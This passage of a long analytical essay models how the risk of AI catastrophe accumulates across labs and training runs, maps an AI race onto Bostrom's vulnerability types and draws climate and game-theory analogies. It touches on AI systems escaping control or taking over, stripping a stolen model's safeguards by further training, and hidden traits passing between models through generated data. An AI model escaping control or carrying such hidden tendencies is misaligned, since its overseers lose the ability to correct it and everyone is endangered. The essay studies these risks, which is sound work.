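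Survivorship is a further complication if the catastrophe would kill everyone, because nobody would be left to see a bad record. People in the 349 dangerous worlds have the same clean record as people in the thousand safe ones. One might conclude that a clean record is no evidence at all, since every observer is bound to see one. The odds would then stay even, and the next draw would still carry a 5% risk.

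That conclusion seems too strong. A man who has survived ten pulls of the trigger has good reason to suspect that the gun is empty, even though he could not have lived to find it loaded. But he can't tell whether he was lucky by looking at other survivors, because none of them will have been shot, even if most players died.

A clean record can also make people careless. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that governments and companies might become complacent after apparent success in aligning AGI, and cites nuclear weapons as a precedent. States behave as if deterrence will succeed forever because it has not failed so far, although the paper calls its eventual failure a statistical near-certainty. Failure is near-certain only if the yearly risk does not keep falling toward zero. At a steady 1% a year, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for 300 years is about 5%. If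 the risk started at 1% a year and halved every decade, the total chance of war would never exceed about 18%. A long peace may reflect luck, people's success in reducing the danger, or both, and the record alone cannot show which.

### When the chance is not small

Some people reject the lottery analogy because they think the outcome is nearly certain. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would almost certainly kill everyone. According to MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), the institute's research scientists similarly believe that building smarter-than-human AI this decade will result in "an unprecedented catastrophe".

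On this view, the models built so far were too weak to destroy humanity, and the first one strong enough almost surely will, so there are no small chances to add up. Past safety is no comfort, because pessimists and optimists both expected it. Restraint by only some of the labs achieves very little. If each of three labs had an independent 95% chance of causing the catastrophe once it built such a system, the total would be 99.99%. If two of them stopped for good, it would still be 95%. Extra labs matter mainly because one of them may build such a system sooner. This is also a common-cause view, since the labs would all fail because the methods they share are inadequate.

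Hendrycks and colleagues are closer to this position than their talk of Russian roulette suggests. They think losing control is "highly likely and the default" if people start an intelligence recursion at full throttle, even with the best existing safeguards. That is a much higher risk than the one-in-six chance of dying in a round of Russian roulette.

Several prominent researchers fall in between. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, quotes Paul Christiano giving a similar figure for an AI takeover if developers take the fastest possible route. The combination formula still works for chances this large, but the combined risk builds up quickly, reaching 75% in two draws.

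People at the other extreme think the danger is too remote to matter. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, is less concerned about AI wiping out humanity than about people using it to oppress, hurt and kill one another. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* discusses a more theoretical doubt from the political scientist James Fearon, who asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that, by hypothesis, nobody can yet conceive of. The paper replies that something hard to conceive of isn't necessarily improbable. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real risk.

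This is a good reply to anyone who treats the risk as zero, but Fearon's difficulty is also a reason to doubt near-certainty. If people can't say much about what a superintelligence would be like, they have little basis for being 95% sure of what it would do. The paper says disaster is not a foregone conclusion, and quotes a 2023 review of the evidence by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI systems pose a large existential risk or that they pose none.

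Someone who is unsure which camp is right should not expect a series of equal draws. Suppose they give equal weight to three possibilities: every model capable of causing a catastrophe has a 95% chance of doing so, a 10% chance, or no chance. They would then put the risk from the first such model at 35%. If the world survives it, the 95% theory becomes hard to believe, and their estimate of the risk from the next model falls to about 7%.

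## Does racing also do damage that adds up?

A release that causes no catastrophe can still do ordinary harm. It may put people out of work faster than they can retrain, or help a fraudster imitate somebody's voice. Such losses do occur, and they add up across releases and labs. The AI Incident Database collects cases where AI systems caused harm or nearly did. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reports that it holds over a thousand. The cases include car crashes, leaked personal data and biased hiring decisions.

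Much of this harm comes from using AI at all, so slower labs would cause it too, but later. Racing adds the harm from skipped testing and leaves everyone else less time to prepare. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that AI is becoming integral to American critical infrastructure faster than people can guard against the risks.

Several writers think ordinary harms add up and also weaken a society's ability to withstand a shock, which would make a catastrophe more likely. If they are right, we can't count these harms separately from the probability of catastrophe.

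### Decisive and accumulative risk

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways AI could permanently ruin humanity's prospects. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt and large-scale, and is typically caused by an uncontrollable superintelligence. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

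Kasirzadeh's term "accumulative risk" describes how a single catastrophe comes about. It differs from accumulated catastrophe probability, which can build up over many training runs even if the catastrophe itself would be decisive. She compares accumulative risk to both greenhouse gas emissions and the build-up of nuclear weapons, although an extra warhead may do no damage and still make a catastrophic war more likely.

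She traces both kinds of catastrophe through the same stages. A disturbance starts, spreads through a network, grows as it spreads, and tips the whole system into a different state. In the decisive case, the disturbance comes only from the superintelligence, which can reach almost every part of society. Each resource it gains helps it gain more and makes it harder to stop.

In the accumulative case, the disturbances come from many ordinary AI systems, each affecting only parts of the economy, politics or the military. The damage grows when these disturbances interact. For example, a government might increase surveillance, citizens might resist, and the government might respond with more surveillance, weakening democratic institutions each time.

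Her main scenario, set in 2040, is called the "perfect storm MISTER", after the initials of its dangers: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. Fake material has made public debate almost impossible. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, too quickly for workers to move into new ones, and the richest 0.1% of people control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into American-led and Chinese-led blocs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, governments fail to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

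The attack is so destructive because the earlier harms have removed the usual means of recovery. People who cannot tell real announcements from fakes are hard to organize in an emergency, financial markets are already unstable, and governments have their own crises. Kasirzadeh argues more generally that a society becomes less able to correct itself as disruptions accumulate, even if it recovers temporarily along the way, so each new disruption is more likely to make the instability worse.

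This is a thought experiment, and she does not estimate how likely the scenario is or how much damage would make a society collapse. She considers the objection that earlier civilizations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, as COVID-19 showed when a local health crisis disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread quickly, but weak evidence that a modern collapse would be permanent, because those economies largely recovered. Connections also help recovery, because regions that escape the worst can send food, medicine and engineers to the others.

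National accounts measure lost output but mostly don't capture lost trust. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) looks at harms that might develop through people's repeated conversations with chatbots. It argues that such harms get less attention than a single catastrophe because they are harder to see and imagine. If so, the damage that matters most for resilience may also be the hardest to measure. The paper presents its scenario as an illustration, not as evidence that it is already happening.

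### Gradual disempowerment

*Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, a position paper by Kulveit and colleagues (2025), describes a route to catastrophe that, unlike Kasirzadeh's scenario, needs no trigger. In it, people lose their economic importance as AI replaces human labor and takes over economic decisions. AI systems also produce a growing share of the culture that shapes what people want. States that no longer depend on their citizens' work have less reason to represent them. Each loss makes the others worse, because economic power influences culture and politics, which in turn influence the economy. The result could be a permanent loss of human control over society, which Kulveit and colleagues consider an existential catastrophe.

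In this scenario, damage accumulates into a catastrophe without any single fatal event. Competition drives this, since a company or state that keeps people in charge may lose to one that does not. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, connects this to individual users, who may come to see reality less accurately or make value judgments that are not really their own. If teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone while producing work that departs from human values, important work could drift away from those values even though every team includes a person.

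*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that the convincing versions of this story depend either on misaligned AI or on a few people gaining too much power. If AI systems did what their owners wanted, people could have them invest their money, give political advice and warn them when they were losing influence. A comment under *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* defending the paper says that even perfectly aligned assistants might not solve collective action problems. In an arms race between small states that each have an AI diplomat, for example, the diplomats might negotiate an end to the race or compete to make binding threats first. The commenter is unsure whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone becomes smarter together.

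In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticizes both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes matters worse. In their scenarios, society moves toward disaster with little meaningful opposition. But people notice what is happening to them, and they organize, strike, vote and pass laws. European kings, for example, lost their powers partly through wars and revolutions.

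Resistance does not guarantee a safe outcome, though. Jedlička gives the example of a healthy bank that fails because its customers believe it will and all withdraw their money. He thinks the mere expectation of very powerful AI could likewise cause severe social conflict before anyone builds it. Resistance might therefore repair some of the damage or become another shock to a weakened society.

### What institutions can absorb

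Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think how fast society is transformed will depend more on how fast people and organizations change. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but testing drugs on patients still takes years. They see existing institutions as a source of stability that needs serious reform, and call resilience the most neglected defense against AI's risks.

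Slow adoption delays harm as well as benefits. If hospitals take five years to adopt a system, regulators have that time to find its faults. But Pendleton and colleagues warn that infrastructure operators are adopting AI before they can do so safely, which suggests that competition can weaken this protection.

Narayanan and Kapoor answered Kasirzadeh in an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They share her concern about inequality, lost trust, mass surveillance and democratic decline, and consider these dangers extremely serious but unlikely to be existential. They also note that her account relies heavily on attackers such as cybercriminals, whereas they worry more about companies and people pursuing their ordinary interests.

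The essay defines resilience as the capacity to deal with harm, so that a society keeps working much as before when a shock strikes. This suggests calculating the hazard by multiplying how often shocks occur by how likely each one is to become a catastrophe. Suppose a serious shock strikes once every five years on average, and a healthy society has a 5% chance of failing to recover from it. The hazard is 0.2 × 0.05, or 1% a year. If weaker institutions raise the chance of failure to 27.5%, the hazard becomes 5.5% a year, even though shocks are no more frequent.

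Resilience would help much less against a superintelligence that could defeat any human response, because failure would be almost certain however good the institutions were. Kapoor and colleagues' case for resilience is therefore stronger for Kasirzadeh's accumulative route than for her decisive one, unless they are right that institutions would slow down even a superintelligence. They reject the idea of an unstoppable superintelligence as technological determinism, and observe that many AI chief executives share it with some of the industry's strongest critics.

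Reducing the number of draws can also weaken resilience. Confining powerful AI to a few companies might mean fewer dangerous training runs, but the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay warns that many applications would then depend on the same few models and share their weaknesses. It compares this to the 2000s, when so many computers ran Microsoft Windows that a single worm could spread widely.

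### Emissions also raise the chance of disaster

Climate change is the usual example of accumulated damage, but it is not purely a sum of small harms. Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who says nuclear weapons pose a small risk of sudden catastrophe, while with climate change "some level of catastrophe is assured" and the main uncertainty is how bad it will be.

Warming is roughly proportional to the total amount of carbon dioxide emitted. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) estimated in 2021 that every trillion tonnes warms the planet by about 0.45°C. The harm from warming increases less regularly, partly because of thresholds. As an ice sheet melts, its surface sinks to lower altitudes where the air is warmer, and beyond some point the sheet may keep shrinking even if the climate warms no further.

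Nobody knows exactly where such thresholds lie, so emitting more does a little damage and also risks crossing one. Suppose a threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 1.5 and 3.5°C of warming. An emitter who adds a millionth of a degree within that range then has a one in two million chance of pushing warming past it.

These draws are dependent because the threshold stays in one place. If the planet reaches 2.5°C without crossing it, the chance of crossing it in the next tenth of a degree is 10%, up from 5% at the start. This is like playing Russian roulette without spinning the cylinder between pulls. But if warming stops short of the threshold, there is no further risk of crossing it.

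Feedbacks are another complication. Warming melts bright ice and exposes dark water, which absorbs more sunlight and causes more warming. If each degree of warming causes a further f degrees, the total is the initial warming multiplied by 1 + f + f² + …, or 1/(1 − f). Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by about 1.2°C without feedbacks. With f = 0.6, that becomes 3°C. If the true value of f is 0.2 lower, the warming is 2°C, but if it is 0.2 higher, the warming is 6°C. Uncertainty about f therefore makes very high warming harder to rule out than very low warming.

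The economist Martin Weitzman showed in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that expected loss can be unlimited when a probability distribution has a fat tail, meaning that the chances of extreme outcomes shrink slowly as the outcomes get worse. Suppose the chance of 4 to 8°C of warming is an eighth of the chance of 2 to 4°C, the chance of 8 to 16°C is an eighth of that, and so on, while the harm grows sixteenfold each time. Each range then adds twice as much to the expected loss as the one before, so the total has no limit. Weitzman called his version of this result the dismal theorem.

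Critics, including the economist William Nordhaus, replied that the expected loss is infinite only under special assumptions about both the tail of the distribution and the value people place on avoiding ruin. Harm also has a limit, because it can't grow once everything has been lost. The expected loss is therefore finite, but unlikely disasters may still account for much of it.

In *Climate Shock* (2015), Gernot Wagner and Weitzman estimated how emissions affect this tail. If greenhouse gases rose from the equivalent of 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide to 700, the median estimate of eventual warming would rise by about a third, from 2.5 to 3.4°C, but the chance of more than 6°C would almost quadruple, from about 3% to about 11%. The IPCC has since narrowed its range for how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, which makes the most extreme outcomes less likely, but the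 chance of extreme warming still rises with emissions.

### When damage raises the hazard

A simple model can include both accumulated catastrophe probability and accumulated damage. Suppose first that a race has a constant catastrophe hazard of 1% a year and does no lasting damage. Over ten years the cumulative hazard is 10 × 0.01 = 0.10, so the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.10), or about 9.5%.

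Now suppose that each year of racing also erodes society's safeguards, which adds half a percentage point to the hazard in every later year. The hazard is 1% in the first year, 1.5% in the second and 5.5% in the tenth. The cumulative hazard is

0.010 + 0.015 + … + 0.055 = 10 × (0.010 + 0.055)/2 = 0.325,

and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.325), or about 28%. The damage has nearly tripled the risk.

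If the annual hazard starts at h and rises by d each year, the cumulative hazard over n years is nh + dn(n − 1)/2. The second term grows roughly with the square of the race's length, which makes long races especially dangerous. With h = 1% and d = 0.5 percentage points, the probability of catastrophe after 20 years is about 68%, compared with 18% if the hazard stays at 1%.

Early damage also matters more than late damage because it raises the hazard for longer. In a ten-year race, the half point added by the first year's racing affects nine later years, compared with only one for the half point added in the ninth year. But early damage is easy to overlook, because halfway through the race the hazard has risen only from 1% to 3% and there is about a 90% chance that no catastrophe has happened.

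In the model so far, damage builds up at a steady rate and nobody repairs it. Jedlička's objection is a reason to add repair, and Kasirzadeh's feedback loops are a reason to let damage build up faster over time. The table compares the results over ten years.

| Effect of racing on safeguards | Hazard in tenth year | Cumulative hazard | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lasting damage | 1.0% | 0.100 | 9.5% |
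| Half a point of damage a year; people repair half of the existing damage each year | 2.0% | 0.180 | 16.5% |
| Half a point of damage a year; no repair | 5.5% | 0.325 | 27.7% |
| Half a point of damage in the first year, then 20% more each year; no repair | 11.4% | 0.499 | 39.3% |

With repair, the hazard levels off at 2% because people eventually repair as much damage each year as racing causes. Whether ordinary harms lead toward catastrophe therefore depends on both their size and how fast people repair them. All these rates are invented, and nobody has measured how much AI's ordinary harms raise the chance of a catastrophe.

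### What remains after a race stops

If people stopped emitting carbon dioxide, much of what they had already emitted would remain and keep the planet warm long afterward. The IPCC has estimated that 15 to 40% of emitted carbon dioxide will stay in the air for more than a thousand years, depending on total emissions.

A training run that ended safely is different, because its risk is normally over unless someone steals the model's weights. A thief can copy the weights, remove the model's safeguards by training it further, and keep using it after its developer has shut down. If each of sixty runs had a 2% chance of ending in theft, the chance of at least one theft would be about 70%. A lab that publishes a model's weights cannot recall them either. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay describes both events as shocks that may or may not lead to harm. The danger from a leaked model may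 shrink as people improve their defenses, or grow as cheaper computers let more people run it.

Another exception is an undetected flaw that passes from one model to the next, which can happen when labs use existing models to generate training data for new ones. In an experiment in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues made a model favor owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a second model on the lists. The second model came to favor owls more too, although the lists never mentioned them. Harmful tendencies spread in the same way. The transfer failed when the two models were built on different base models, but a lab that trains new versions from the same base would not have that protection. A run that seemed to end safely might therefore make later ones more dangerous. Unlike a stolen copy, such a flaw does no further harm if the lab withdraws every affected model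 and trains no successors.

Knowledge also remains after a race ends. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay notes that the know-how for building capable models is already widespread, and that better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost of building them. Anyone who restarted the race could begin close to where it stopped. Safety research would remain too, so a restarted race could be safer or more dangerous than the first.

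Eroded safeguards are the closest parallel to carbon. In the model without repair, ten years of racing add five percentage points to the yearly hazard. If weak safeguards matter only because they make new AI systems more dangerous, this extra hazard disappears while nobody trains or uses such systems. But if the race then resumed, the hazard in its first year would be 6% instead of the original 1%. If weak safeguards also leave society exposed to wars, pandemics or cyberattacks, the extra 5% a year continues after the labs stop, giving a 22% chance of catastrophe over the next five years. Repairing half of the remaining damage each year would reduce that to about 9%.

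## Which type of vulnerability is a risky AI race?

Bostrom's four types classify dangers by who causes the devastation and why. They don't distinguish harm that accumulates as damage from harm that accumulates as probability, so it isn't obvious where a race that endangers everyone but usually hurts nobody belongs. In a footnote, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* puts a race to build superintelligence in Type 2a, alongside the safe first strike. Each of the other types also matches some part of a race and would call for a different remedy.

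### Type 1: does anyone want to use the weapon?

A Type 1 disaster is caused by the apocalyptic residual, and it resembles a race in that one bad outcome among many attempts can be enough. Bostrom notes that when several actors each have some independent chance of doing something alone, the chance that at least one does it approaches certainty as their number grows. The combination formula gives the same result for training runs.

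In Type 1, however, the draws concern people's motives. The weapon works as its maker intends, and the uncertainty is whether anyone who can build it wants to use it. In an AI lab, the motives are ordinary and the uncertainty is about the technology. A model might escape its developers' control even if they all wanted it to be safe.

"Easy nukes", Bostrom's leading example of Type 1, is also partly a case of accumulated damage. Suppose a million people could each build a bomb, and each independently has a one in a thousand chance of wanting to use it. About 1,000 of them would attack, and the number would almost certainly fall between 900 and 1,100. Each attack would destroy a city, so the losses would add up. Chance would affect which cities were destroyed but would have little effect on the total.

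Bostrom's "moderately easy bio-doom", the case of the germ that a small team could make in a year, is a closer match. If the same work produced only one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive, so it might not count as a civilizational vulnerability. He thinks the germ would probably bring down civilization within a few years. If 200 teams could make it and each had a 1% chance of wanting to release it, the chance of at least one release would be 87%. There is no damage until a release, just as there is none in an AI race that has not yet ended in catastrophe.

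The difference in motives still affects which precautions work. Background checks on biologists could reduce the risk from the germ, but similar checks on AI researchers would do little about a model that its developers misunderstand.

A race could still leave behind a Type 1 vulnerability. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) worries most that superintelligence would discover "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple technologies that could end humanity. He also describes how a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt spent only a few hundred dollars retraining an openly available language model to make it far more helpful to someone trying to produce a pandemic agent. With models like that in circulation, the apocalyptic residual matters again, because the motive to cause destruction would come from the user.

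### Type 2a: a known risk and a feared rival

Type 2a, in which powerful actors have incentives to cause devastation, doesn't at first seem to describe the labs. A state that launches a first strike intends to destroy its enemy, but no lab would gain from a catastrophe.

Bostrom describes this kind of case in a thought experiment called "Castle Bravissimo", after the miscalculated Castle Bravo test. He imagines that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and that scientists could miss this as easily as they made the Castle Bravo error. The first nuclear test, in 1945, would then have ended life on Earth.

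He then alters the story so that the scientists know the danger. Careful calculations give a 1% chance that a nuclear explosion will ignite the atmosphere, and finding out for certain would take ten more years of study. The leaders of the Manhattan Project would presumably want humanity to wait those ten years. But they would also fear that Germany had an advanced bomb project, and that Hitler might not stop for a 1% risk of destroying the world. They might decide to go ahead with the test to make a Nazi nuclear monopoly less likely.

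Nobody in this story wants a catastrophe, but rivalry gives the people in charge a reason to risk one. Bostrom therefore says the race fits Type 2a, with probabilistic harm. The harm is a risk externality, the part of a risk that falls on people other than the one who takes it. A farmer in Brazil, for example, would share the 1% chance of death without any say in the decision.

His footnote on superintelligence applies the same reasoning to AI. He writes that in unfavorable circumstances, a leading developer might have to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and losing its lead to a developer willing to take greater risks. He cites *Racing to the Precipice*, the model in which teams give up safety to win. A lab in that position resembles the Manhattan Project in the altered story, with a less careful competitor in place of Germany.

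The argument for going ahead depends on how good the evidence about the rival is. Many Manhattan Project scientists justified their work by the danger of a Nazi bomb, yet they continued after Germany's defeat. Bostrom also mentions an account by Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, which suggests that the physicist Werner Heisenberg discussed a runaway chain reaction with Hitler and that this may have further dampened Hitler's enthusiasm for the bomb. Germany may therefore have been more cautious than the Americans supposed.

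*Against racing to AGI* makes a similar point about AI, noting that the case for racing partly rests on the assumption that somebody else is racing too, or is likely to. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* mentions that a US congressional commission recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI in 2024, but finds that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Competition among American labs is much easier to see, so the Type 2a description is better supported for companies than for the two governments.

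An AI race might also create a safe first strike in the original, military sense. Some analysts fear that advanced AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make an impenetrable missile defense possible. James Fearon expects countermeasures to defeat such efforts. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make states quick to shoot in a crisis. This would be a second Type 2a danger, separate from the risk of losing control of a model, and making models safe would not remove it.

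### Type 0: would coordinated labs have gone ahead?

If a model escapes control, the catastrophe will be an accident, which suggests Type 0. But Bostrom's test is whether the key actors would have gone ahead even if they had been adequately coordinated. If they went ahead only because of their rivals, the cause is a coordination failure.

He admits that the test can be hard to apply. In the original "Castle Bravissimo", it is unclear how much of the blame belongs to rivalry and how much to miscalculation, so he chose the physics experiment that creates strange matter as a cleaner example of Type 0. Even there he sees some coordination failure, because officials who fund particle accelerators may care more about scientific curiosity than the public does, and nations compete for scientific prestige.

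The labs' leaders gave some evidence on this question when they endorsed a slower pace in September 2026. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, report that each company could in theory have slowed its own work at any time, but that the leaders' proposals depended on collaboration and, to some extent, government regulation. Anthropic and OpenAI were also heading toward potentially record-breaking stock market listings, although OpenAI said it would hold off that year. People who would slow down only if their rivals did are in a Type 2a situation.

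This evidence is weaker than it may look, because an executive gives up little by favoring a slowdown that depends on everyone else. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported that the industry was split over the calls for a coordinated slowdown. A leader who wants to go more slowly may also still intend to build superintelligence eventually.

A perfectly coordinated world might in fact accept a large risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom supposes that people have 40 years left to live on average, and that superintelligence could raise this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone's death rate as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old. If an immediate launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it increases life expectancy as long as

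(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%.

This is the simplest of his models. When he adds safety progress and people's reluctance to gamble with their lives, the best policy is often to pause for months or a few years once AGI is ready, and then launch it. The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Someone who counted future generations as well as people now alive would accept far less risk, because extinction would prevent those generations from existing.

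Bostrom's typology has no obvious place for a catastrophe that results from a risk humanity knowingly takes together. Suppose that a world authority accepted Bostrom's premises and launched an AI at a known 10% risk of catastrophe, and the catastrophe occurred. This would not be Type 2a, because rivalry would not have caused it. It would not fit Type 0 well either, because a Type 0 technology carries a hidden risk and this authority knew the odds.

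Coordination may also reduce a risk without removing it. Suppose racing labs would launch a system with a 20% chance of catastrophe but, if properly coordinated, would work on it for two more years and launch at 5%. Rivalry then accounts for 15 of the 20 percentage points. The other five would remain even if a treaty ended the race, so safety research would still be needed.

Rivalry can also lead developers to miss hidden flaws. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) lists unsafe development races among the social conditions that make AI accidents more likely. One such accident is the release of a system whose misalignment its developers have not recognized. As in Type 0, the developers would not have known about the flaw. But the race would have caused their ignorance if they skipped another six months of testing to stay ahead and that testing would have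 exposed the flaw.

### Type 2b: is a small chance a slight damage?

In Type 2b, many actors each take some "slightly damaging action". An AI race might belong here, alongside "worse global warming", if slightly raising the probability of catastrophe counts as slightly damaging.

A risky AI race can count as Type 2b if damage means expected harm. A training run with a 0.1% chance of killing eight billion people causes eight million expected deaths. Nobody would ordinarily call that slight, but it is less than 1% of the 1.2 billion deaths needed to reach Bostrom's threshold for devastation. His treatment of "Castle Bravissimo" supports this reading. If imposing a 1% risk on the world counts as harm in Type 2a, it is hard to see why a 0.1% risk should not count in Type 2b.

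The rest of the definition is harder to meet, because it requires the combined effect to be devastation. Measured by expected harm, 163 such runs would reach the threshold, because together they carry a 15% chance of killing everyone. But Bostrom defines devastation as a destructive event, and after 163 runs there would be an 85% chance that nobody had died. If devastation has to actually happen, the small risks must add up to near certainty, and reaching a 95% chance would take about 3,000 runs.

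If damage means harm that actually occurs, a race doesn't fit Type 2b. Almost all runs do no catastrophic damage, and the run that causes the catastrophe does all of it, so no run is slightly damaging. This reading fits better with Bostrom's distinction between Types 2a and 2b, which depends on whether any single actor could devastate civilization. One power station cannot overheat the planet even in the worst case, but one lab that lost control of a sufficiently powerful model might devastate civilization alone. This reading therefore puts the lab back in Type 2a.

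The number of actors also counts against classifying the race as Type 2b. Bostrom's Type 2b involves a great many individually insignificant actors, while only a handful of companies build frontier models. Each company may make many draws, but its board of directors can stop the whole series. The investors, engineers and customers who each speed up the race a little are more numerous and come closer to his description.

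The expected-harm reading is useful for deciding how seriously to take a small risk, but it doesn't make the risk work like pollution. A better candidate for Type 2b is the ordinary damage that many AI systems together may do to a society's ability to recover from shocks.

### What each label would recommend

Bostrom considers four ways to stabilize a vulnerable world:

1. Restrict technological development.
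2. Change people's motives, so that the world no longer has a large population with the full human range of them.
3. Establish extremely effective preventive policing.
4. Establish effective global governance.

He thinks the first two offer only limited protection, while the last two together could deal with most vulnerabilities. Which of the four matters most depends on the type of vulnerability.

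| Type | What would help most | Applied to an AI race |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Preventive policing | Stop dangerous people from obtaining or misusing powerful models |
| Type 2a | Global governance, and better relations among a few rivals | Bind every lab and government to the same limits |
| Type 2b | Global governance, with ordinary enforcement | Make each lab answer for its share of the harm |
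| Type 0 | More caution and research before anyone uses the technology | Study a system for longer, even if nobody else is building one |

Completely stopping technological development would mean ending nearly all invention, which Bostrom considers unrealistic and ruinous. He is more hopeful about slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones. Even a month's delay could matter if a technology poses a significant risk every month until defenses are ready.

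In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that Bostrom gives up on this route too quickly because Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls at random from an urn. A good mechanic can repair a car with tens of thousands of parts because he knows roughly how they fit together. A map of possible technologies might likewise show where the black balls are, so that people could leave them in the urn. For AI, some of this map already exists, since several labs openly say they are trying to build superintelligence. But it doesn't show how capable a model must be before it becomes dangerous, which is the most important detail.

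Changing motives is much more promising in Type 2a than in Type 1. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut Type 1 risk by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilization. Suppose the number is equally likely to fall in each of four ranges: 1 to 10, 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000, or 1,000 to 10,000. Halving the number of attackers prevents devastation only if the number needed lies between the new total and the old one. On a logarithmic scale, a factor of two covers about 0.3 of one tenfold range, or 7.5% of all four.

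Type 2a involves only a few actors to persuade. Bostrom observes that the safe first strike would be much less alarming if the two sides felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging rival projects, because in their model less enmity means less risk.

The classification matters most for policing. For Type 1, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a necklace fitted with cameras and microphones and officers respond to anything suspicious. At $140 per person per year, it would cost less than 1% of world output. He does not say whether it would be desirable overall. Anyone who mistook the AI race itself for a Type 1 problem would have a reason to monitor eight billion people, even though a few companies make the decisions that matter.

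For Type 2a, he doubts that domestic surveillance would help, and notes that stronger state control has often made wars worse. But he is thinking mainly of states as the actors. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are all subject to American law, so one government could settle much of their rivalry without any world authority. Competition between the United States and China does need global governance.

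Bostrom says effective global governance would make a Type 2a problem easy to solve, because it could forbid every state to use the technology destructively. But such governance is hard to achieve. Decades of fear during the Cold War produced only limited nuclear disarmament, although countries did agree to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. An expert cited in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) says persuading companies and countries to slow the AI race could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear arms treaties.

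Types 2a and 2b both call for this sort of agreement, but the choice between them affects enforcement. Bostrom says that in "worse global warming", governments can hold polluters accountable after the fact and tolerate a few who escape, because dangerous levels of emissions take time to accumulate. The damage from a reckless training run might arrive all at once, so a government would have to act on the risk before the run took place.

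The labels are also a poor guide to how great the danger is. Bostrom's hypothesis concerns capabilities that make devastation extremely likely, but labs can have Type 2a incentives when the total risk is only 10%. In the earlier example of twelve runs a year, each with a 1% chance of catastrophe, the total risk is 45% after five years but takes about 25 years to reach 95%. If that race ended safely after five years, the world would have run a 45% risk of catastrophe without meeting his definition. Nielsen argues that vulnerability is a matter of degree, so people should ask how vulnerable the world is. By that standard, cutting the five-year risk from 45% to 10% would be a major improvement, even though the race would still be Type 2a.

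## Why would labs race towards a shared catastrophe?

The labs in a Type 2a race endanger themselves as well as everyone else. Unlike a factory owner who lives upstream of his own pollution, they could not escape a catastrophe that destroyed civilization. Self-interest alone should therefore make them somewhat careful, but how careful depends on what each lab expects its rivals to do. Economists disagree about whether a larger shared loss would make labs hold back.

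### When a catastrophe can happen only once

*You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2002) studies dangers that can strike only once and that depend on how careful several parties are. Its main example is airline security. An airline that screens every bag checked in with it can still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from a careless airline. Because a plane can be destroyed only once, an airline gains less from screening its own bags when its partners don't screen theirs.

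They apply the same reasoning to a bank whose branches can each bankrupt the whole firm, as one trader in Singapore did to Barings. They also apply it to computer networks, where a virus that gets in through one machine can damage all the others. These cases are closer to AI, because a catastrophe at one lab would hurt every lab.

Suppose two labs have 100 each, and both would lose all of it in a catastrophe. A careless lab has a 50% chance of causing one, and either lab can remove its own risk by spending 40 on safety. The table shows a lab's expected cost.

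| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Lab is careful | 40 | 90 |
| Lab is careless | 50 | 75 |

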